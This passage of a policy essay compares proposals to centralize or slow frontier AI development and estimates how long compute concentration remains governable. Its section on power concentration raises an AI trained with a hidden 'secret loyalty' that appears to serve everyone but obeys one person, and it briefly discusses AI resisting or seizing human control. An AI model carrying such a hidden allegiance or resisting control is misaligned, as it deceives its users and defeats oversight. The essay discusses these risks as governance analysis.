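MAGIC would be the only organization in the world allowed to train a model above a compute threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10²⁴ operations. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach that in about a day. MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and move on to more capable ones only if it succeeded. Any country could join the treaty and share the benefits, but only selected researchers would see the most advanced work. They would sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar work elsewhere if they left.

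The proposal does not specify a voting rule or address political feasibility. It suggests a neutral host such as Singapore. Since November 2026, non-American operators there have needed an American licence to import advanced chips. The host's neutrality would matter little if one member controlled the hardware.

In a national project, one government would bring its country's frontier developers together. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines an American version. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The government and the project's managers would make the decisions. Allied countries might get access to the models but would have no vote unless the government gave them one.

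A compute reserve would centralize the supply of chips instead of the development of models. In Sastry and colleagues' sketch, one government or several would buy most or all of the best AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace that seemed safe. The reserve might review the evidence every six months. If it thought AI was advancing too quickly, it could fill half of each order and keep the other half for at least six more months, renting out those chips for less risky work in the meantime.

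The reserve would be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, matching all the compute in operation worldwide at the end of that year would cost around $500 billion. Newer chips give more computing per dollar, so the actual cost would be lower, but the world's stock is growing quickly. At the rate computing has been getting cheaper, a stored chip also loses 13% to 16% of its value in six months.

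The strictest design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping frontier development everywhere, possibly for decades. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could keep running.

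Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and nearly five years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would therefore have little reason to worry about clusters below the limit, as long as owners didn't combine them. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they were allowed.

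| Design | Who decides | Who may leave | Who can be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Member states; no agreed voting rule | Members can withhold money | Non-members, from the laboratory's models |
| MAGIC | Treaty members; no voting rule proposed | Not specified; states outside would lose access to AI chips | All other developers; most members' researchers, from advanced work |
| National project | One government and the project's managers | Companies only if the government allows it | Foreign states and all unapproved developers |
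| Compute reserve | The reserve's operators | Buyers, if they can do without its chips | Any buyer the operators do not trust |
| MIRI treaty | A council that starts with the United States and China | States outside would face chip controls and perhaps sanctions | Everyone, from frontier training |

Most of these designs make leaving difficult because a country that could walk out with its chips and researchers could start a rival project, and the others would have to prepare for that. But a member that can't easily leave has little protection if the others begin to abuse their power. Making the monopoly more stable therefore weakens one of the main checks on it.

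### Would one project end the race?

The first argument for centralization is that a single project would have no rivals to race, so its managers could delay a training run without losing customers. Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for a serious accident. If each of five independent projects had a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%.

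Hausenloy and colleagues argue that regulators who test only finished models may arrive too late, since a model can become dangerous during training. They want constant oversight in one place, with the power to stop a training run partway through. This is a good argument for inspectors who can interrupt training, but a government could also send such inspectors to five separate laboratories.

Forethought doubts that the gain from centralizing development would be large. Teams within one project might still compete, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition can even improve safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and some customers prefer safer products.

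Amodei (2026) makes a similar claim about a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. As the head of a leading developer, he has an obvious stake in this account. The account is also compatible with a race in the opposite direction, which he calls "very real".

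The effect on rivalry between countries is harder to predict. The five developers in Epoch AI's table together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. A project that pooled all this compute could move faster than any of them. A larger American lead might make the world safer, because the project could pause for longer before building a superintelligent system. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused.

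But China might respond by merging its own developers. If both countries multiplied their leading project's compute by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay the same. Forethought also suggests that China might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had created a national project to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop when caution mattered most.

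An international project that included China would avoid this problem, which is an important advantage of MAGIC over a national project. But it would work only if each member believed the others had no secret project, so it would need much of the same monitoring as a treaty between separate developers.

### Fewer sites to secure

A single project would give thieves fewer targets than several would, and a government could protect it as closely as its most sensitive secrets. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, divide scientists into separate groups and monitor their lives outside work. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 even though it employed about 130,000 people. The precedent is less reassuring than they suggest, because Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked on the project.

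A single project would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects centralization to make theft harder but to give attackers, especially China, more reason to try. Centralization would therefore do more to keep model weights away from weaker groups than from a determined great power. Some security weaknesses also grow with the number of people and buildings, so one very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones.

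The comparison depends on how well several projects could protect themselves. If the American government provided or required strong security at each laboratory, centralization would add less security. Forethought thinks this is feasible, but admits that its researchers are not security experts and lists the question among the ways its overall view could be wrong.

### Public legitimacy and the larger prize

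Sastry and colleagues argue that private companies lose legitimacy as their decisions begin to affect all of humanity. An international project could have a better claim to make such decisions, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) also recommends MAGIC and says it would give the world democratic oversight of highly dangerous AI.

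The conclusion doesn't follow from the design. Public ownership removes the profit motive but doesn't determine who can dismiss the people in charge. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC, and the MIRI treaty would start with only those two countries on its council. The Chinese government is not democratically accountable, and neither government answers to voters in Brazil or Malaysia.

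Sastry and colleagues write that a CERN for AI could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. They see no widespread agreement on how to govern it and doubt that existing proposals are satisfactory. They warn that, in the worst case, centralization makes it more likely that "an oppressive or illegitimate government" will monopolise the technology. They also worry that a compute reserve might give too much power to its member states or to the officials who run it.

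Forethought describes how a single national project could make it easier for a small group to seize power:

- The group could keep the best AI to itself, because no rival would have anything similar and the project wouldn't need to sell its best system to keep up.
- Someone could train a "secret loyalty" into the AI, so that it appeared to serve everyone but obeyed one person. With fewer independent experts outside the project, nobody might notice.
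- The project would work more closely with the government than several companies could, which would leave fewer institutions able to resist either of them.

Taking over a centralized project would also bring more power than taking over one company among several. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become, in effect, a world government. Whoever took over that project would gain that power. This scenario is speculative, but supporters of centralization can't easily dismiss it, because they usually also expect AI to become extremely powerful.

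Supporters of centralization can reply that competition may also end with one winner. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity, warned that a small lead could become a decisive advantage for one company or state. Scher and colleagues think that, on the present course, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, with very little public oversight. If so, a badly governed public project might be no more dangerous than the company that would otherwise have won.

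Forethought argues that governments can limit a leader's advantage without merging it with its rivals. They could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best. These rules would need an agency strong enough to enforce them against a very powerful company, and licensing is difficult for the same reason.

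A single project can have internal checks too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that one team estimate the risk of catastrophe and a separate team manage it, and that the project prepare for "internal power grabs". These measures would probably catch honest mistakes but work less well against the project's own leaders, who could ignore the plan or replace the people responsible for it. Forethought similarly argues that a monopoly can change the checks written into its own rules, whereas a company with rivals has to compete to survive.

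Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be slightly harmful or worse because it concentrates power. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that resists human control below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve that problem. Much of the disagreement comes from these estimates, because people who think AI is more likely to seize control may accept more concentration of human power to prevent it.

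Some people favor centralizing frontier development early because they expect it to be centralized anyway and want the project to be well designed. Rising costs push towards fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. Suppose it costs $10 billion to develop a frontier model and the market is worth $25 billion. Two developers that split the market equally would each receive $12.5 billion and make a profit. A government that wants close involvement can also hire private companies, as it does for weapons.

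### Between one project and many

Suppose a government licenses three companies to train frontier models and forbids everyone else. This disperses power more than a single project would, because each company has experts who can judge the others' claims, and customers can switch. No company can block the others, but the government can stop all three, and its power to refuse a fourth licence protects them from competition. Three equal companies would score about 3,333 on the concentration index, which is very high. They could still race each other. The arrangement therefore has some of the dangers of both a market and a monopoly. Its main advantage is that outsiders could still expose a company that misused its position.

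A shared cluster separates control of the hardware from control of the models. Several developers could keep their own staff and designs but train on machines that a public body owned. Inspectors would have one site to watch, and the developers could watch each other. Knowledge would stay spread among the developers, but the cluster's operator could stop any of them by cutting off their compute. Rules guaranteeing equal access and quick appeals would limit this power if the operator obeyed them.

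Forethought suggests limiting a central project to initial training and safety testing. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve competition in products, but the project would still decide which capabilities others received and would have its newest model before anyone else.

Under a scheme that Sastry and colleagues compared to the locks on nuclear weapons, several parties must approve a large training run. This spreads the power to start a run, but they warn that it could also concentrate enormous power in each party that can veto one.

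The voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose there are three parties, each of which independently approves a safe run 95% of the time and mistakenly approves a dangerous one 10% of the time:

| Rule | Safe runs that go ahead | Dangerous runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 86% | 0.1% |
| Any two must approve | 99% | 2.8% |

If any two of the three parties can approve a run, no single party has a veto, but 28 times as many dangerous runs get through as under unanimity. That figure assumes the parties judge independently, which real parties would not do, since they would probably rely on the same tests and make some of the same mistakes. Unanimity makes sense if one dangerous run could cause a catastrophe, while a two-thirds rule makes more sense if the main danger is that one party will block its rivals.

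A veto is useful only if its holder understands what it is approving. Until privacy-protecting checks work well enough, the parties would need to know details of the training run that competitors and spies would value.

### Proposals from the year of the slowdown calls

The leading developers' own proposals in late 2026 would keep several companies at the frontier. Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a law and rejects stopping or pausing development altogether. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the law would require developers to assess risks before training or internally using a new frontier model. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test it, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. An authority could halt training or deployment if a model posed unacceptable risks or fell short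 of the safety standard for its abilities.

The remaining principle is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the authority could extend, before a much more capable model could help improve its successor. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research. The waiting period would apply to every frontier developer, so no company would lose time to a domestic rival by waiting, but an American law would not cover Chinese developers.

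Using existing chokepoints would give one authority a veto over frontier training without giving it an AI laboratory of its own. This is an important safeguard because officials who can only block training gain less from abusing their position than officials who also own the most capable AI. Officials with only a veto could still favour one company by approving its models more quickly.

OpenAI proposed on the same day that developers agree on limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI wants common standards partly because its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. In their paper, Hinton and his co-authors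 ask for government action, including auditors inside the companies, limits on how quickly capabilities grow, and the power to interrupt dangerous experiments.

Other people consider such measures too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, also called for a ban in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). A universal ban avoids the question of who should run the single permitted project, but it gives up the benefits that MAGIC was supposed to share, and governments would still have to agree on the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

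*AI 2040* had already offered a different answer in July. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the leaders and lets governments see what developers are doing. The plan relies on joint regulation by rival states but deliberately increases the number of frontier developers. *AI 2040* recommends it partly out of fear that whoever won a race would hold too much power.

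The plan would also put a lot of trust in the two governments. In the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, critics worried that the United States and China might adopt the plan and then move to a more authoritarian version. A defender conceded the point but replied that rival plans have the same weakness, and that this one at least gives more companies and countries frontier AI and lets the public see more. That reply is fair if the alternative is a single secret project, but less convincing if it is a modest law that never gives two governments joint control of AI.

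In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly reflecting humanity's diversity should decide the pace of frontier AI, instead of companies or national governments. This addresses the complaint that neither Amodei nor a council of two great powers can speak for everyone. But the assembly would own no chips, so the companies and governments that do would still have to carry out its decisions.

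## How long compute will stay concentrated enough to govern

Plans to license, slow or centralize frontier AI assume that advanced AI will keep needing compute that few can supply. Much of the anti-monopoly case assumes this too, since owning compute would give a company little power if everyone had enough. "Advanced AI" can mean the best models of the day, or models with a particular ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software. For at least several more years, few developers are likely to have enough compute for the best models. A particular ability spreads much sooner, often within a year of first appearing.

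### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Better training methods let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. If the operations needed fall by a factor r every year, they fall tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln r years. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. It will take 10²⁵ after:

- ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, if efficiency improves threefold a year;
- ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, if it improves sixfold.

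After five years at the threefold rate, about 120 chips could do what the 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example does in 96 days. At the sixfold rate, four chips could, but that figure is unreliable because the rates are very uncertain and may not hold for small training runs.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites. The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama family, where the training method was the same, to see how much extra compute alone raised the score. A one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. Better methods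 added about 0.297 points a year at the frontier, so they did the work of multiplying compute each year by:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates range from 1 to 50 because the results for the Llama models varied widely. At 1, the compute needed would never fall, and at 50 it would fall tenfold in seven months. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

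Small developers may gain much less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total improvement of about 3,360-fold, compared with the 2024 study's 22,000-fold over a decade, and finds that the improvement depends on the size of the training run. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, it could be only 20-fold. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the progress (measured logarithmically) came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers can't repeat that switch, so the past decade may be a poor guide to the next. But AI systems that do AI research could speed up the search for better methods.

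### What this does to a fixed threshold

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already a poor guide to which models are most capable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch's capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold would cover GPT-4 but not the much stronger Kimi K2.5, unless the European Commission designated it individually. Better methods may explain only part of the difference, because a developer can also save compute by training on the output of a larger model, and the compute used to train that larger model doesn't count towards the new model's total.

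A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The first known model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold ninefold every two years to keep covering that capability. If it falls sixfold a year, they would have to lower the threshold 36-fold over the same period. They would therefore have to choose much sooner than if only chip prices were falling whether to license many modest developers or exempt dangerous models.

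### Why the frontier may stay out of reach

Better methods help the largest developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The paper adapts this idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data.

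Suppose a large developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a small one can use only 10²⁴, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. The small developer could match the large one's present model in about four years. But Epoch AI finds that compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the large developer kept up that pace and the small one's compute stayed the same, the large one's advantage in compute would grow from 100-fold to 2,500-fold in two years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if fivefold growth continues for another few years, the largest training runs of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

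Recent training runs don't clearly show this growth. The largest run that Epoch AI identifies used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is roughly 86 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and other developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers another explanation, which is that the big companies spent heavily on experiments to find better methods before committing to expensive runs. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked the improvements its rivals had found. If so, a developer's total compute is now a better guide to its prospects than the size of its largest run.

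Total compute and cluster size do support the idea that the frontier is moving. At 40% utilisation, the 500,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic rented at Project Rainier could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. Epoch AI also said OpenAI and Anthropic had been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and expected this to continue through 2026.

According to Epoch AI, about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips or more clusters.

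The performance effect also matters less once performance on a task nears its ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the largest developers gain almost nothing from doing it better. Similarly, a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if a far better model exists. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed.

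### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, a developer splits a run among several clusters, while in decentralised training many people contribute their own computers over the internet.

Distributed training suits the largest companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Each of the dispersed sites would draw more than 800 megawatts, so it would be hard for inspectors to miss. But inspectors would have to combine records from different sites to recognise that they were part of a single run, and an order to stop the run would have to reach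 every site.

Decentralised training is a greater threat to oversight because it needs no large site. Its main obstacle is slow connections. If home computers uploading 60 megabits a second shared every update, training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods compress the updates and let each computer, or group of computers, work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing results. These methods make training less efficient, and by a rough extrapolation, a run split among 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one in a single cluster.

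In July 2026, *Agora* (2026) described a 40-day run on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, that anyone could join or leave. It achieved 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. The model had 8.6 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations for each weight and token:

6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations

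That is about one four-thousandth of 10²⁶. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger run, also open to anyone, that produced a model with 72 billion weights. The model performed nearly as well as models of similar scale trained on ordinary clusters, although their data and training methods differed too much for a strict comparison.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs but were growing 20-fold a year. If decentralised and frontier runs both kept growing at their current rates, the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks that such runs are technically feasible but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. The largest active network it found performed 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would need three and a half years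 to perform 10²⁶. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's size but not one at today's frontier.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents the technique as a way round compute concentration. Anti-monopoly writers could welcome that prospect, while safety researchers would worry about it.

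### Compute used after training

Developers increasingly improve a model after its main training run. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and further training favours the better ones. A finished model can also give better answers if it uses more computation on each question. A compute threshold based only on the main training run leaves out the computation used in both of these ways.

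Generating attempts needs much less communication between chips than ordinary training, so it is easier to spread over many sites. In its INTELLECT-2 project, the developer Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 contributors' machines in this way. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

This weakens oversight of large sites, but small developers remain at a disadvantage. A company with a million chips can generate more attempts, run more experiments and keep more copies of the finished model running at once. A regulator could respond by monitoring each developer's total compute instead of single training runs. That total would include compute used to serve customers, so it would be a weaker sign that a new model was being developed.

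### Chips from outside the American-led supply chain

A worldwide chip registry would have a large gap if China made many advanced chips and didn't register them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations reached the same percentage even though it assumed Huawei would make two million chips.

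High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. About a third of its chips for 2026 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if smuggling brought in ten times as much usable memory as Huawei's domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Its chips would also remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

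Other accounts give more weight to China's progress. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese developers run strong models on domestic chips and have begun to train some models on them, and that production of these chips has accelerated as American controls have tightened. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that domestic suppliers would win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. That projection is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, because half of a market with few imports can still be small by world standards.

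The absolute number of chips matters more than Huawei's share for governing a particular capability. Chips equal to 880,000 H100s would fill 29 clusters, each equal to 30,000 H100s. Even if weaker software halved their useful speed, these clusters could carry out more than a dozen training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. China's own output is far too small to match American compute, but it is large enough that the United States can't rely on chip controls to keep China from developing a capability that requires a training run of that size.

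### The lag of open-weight models

Someone who wants a capability doesn't need to train a model if a developer has published the weights of one that has it. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open models in 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found the stronger of AISI's two models "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. The tests differ too much to show a steady trend, and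 public tests may overstate open models' abilities if developers have tuned the models for those tests.

Even the longer estimates leave little time to govern AI through compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the performance of frontier models within a year. It also reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

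Open-weight releases can spread a capability within months because one well-equipped developer can publish a model for everyone. By contrast, the compute needed to train a model to a given capability takes one to two years to fall tenfold at the central rates. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026 took only 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, equivalent to four to six days on the 30,000-chip cluster. A government would therefore have to supervise fairly modest training runs, many of them in China, to use compute to control who could publish such models.

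### What each side can still rely on

Controlling compute lets regulators oversee frontier development for longer than it lets them contain any one capability. A regulator that watches the few largest developers can require tests before a new capability appears, and will usually learn of the capability before it spreads. It may then have only 4 to 7 months before an open model has the same capability. Pilz and colleagues recommend using this time to build defences, which requires developers to tell governments what they have found. They expect oversight of the largest developers to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Where defence is much harder than attack, a few months' notice may not help much, and governments would need to restrict the capability itself.

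The anti-monopoly argument depends less on compute staying hard to get, because market power can outlast the bottleneck that created it. Pilz and colleagues describe how an early leader can build its models into products that customers already use, use its early profits to expand, or shut out smaller competitors. Long contracts, such as Nvidia's with CoreWeave, can also outlast a lead in model quality.

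The evidence that power will last is weaker for AI developers than for the companies that supply their chips and data centres. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. Customers who switch to these models will still need chips and data centres to run them.

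Governments could therefore lose compute as a lever for governing AI before the harms of concentration end. Efficient methods, open weights and Chinese chips might put dangerous capabilities within many people's reach while the same few companies kept their customers, contracts and data centres. Compute rules aimed at a particular capability become less useful the longer governments wait to adopt them. Antitrust remedies could still be worth adopting once compute is no longer scarce, though by then the companies might be harder to dislodge.
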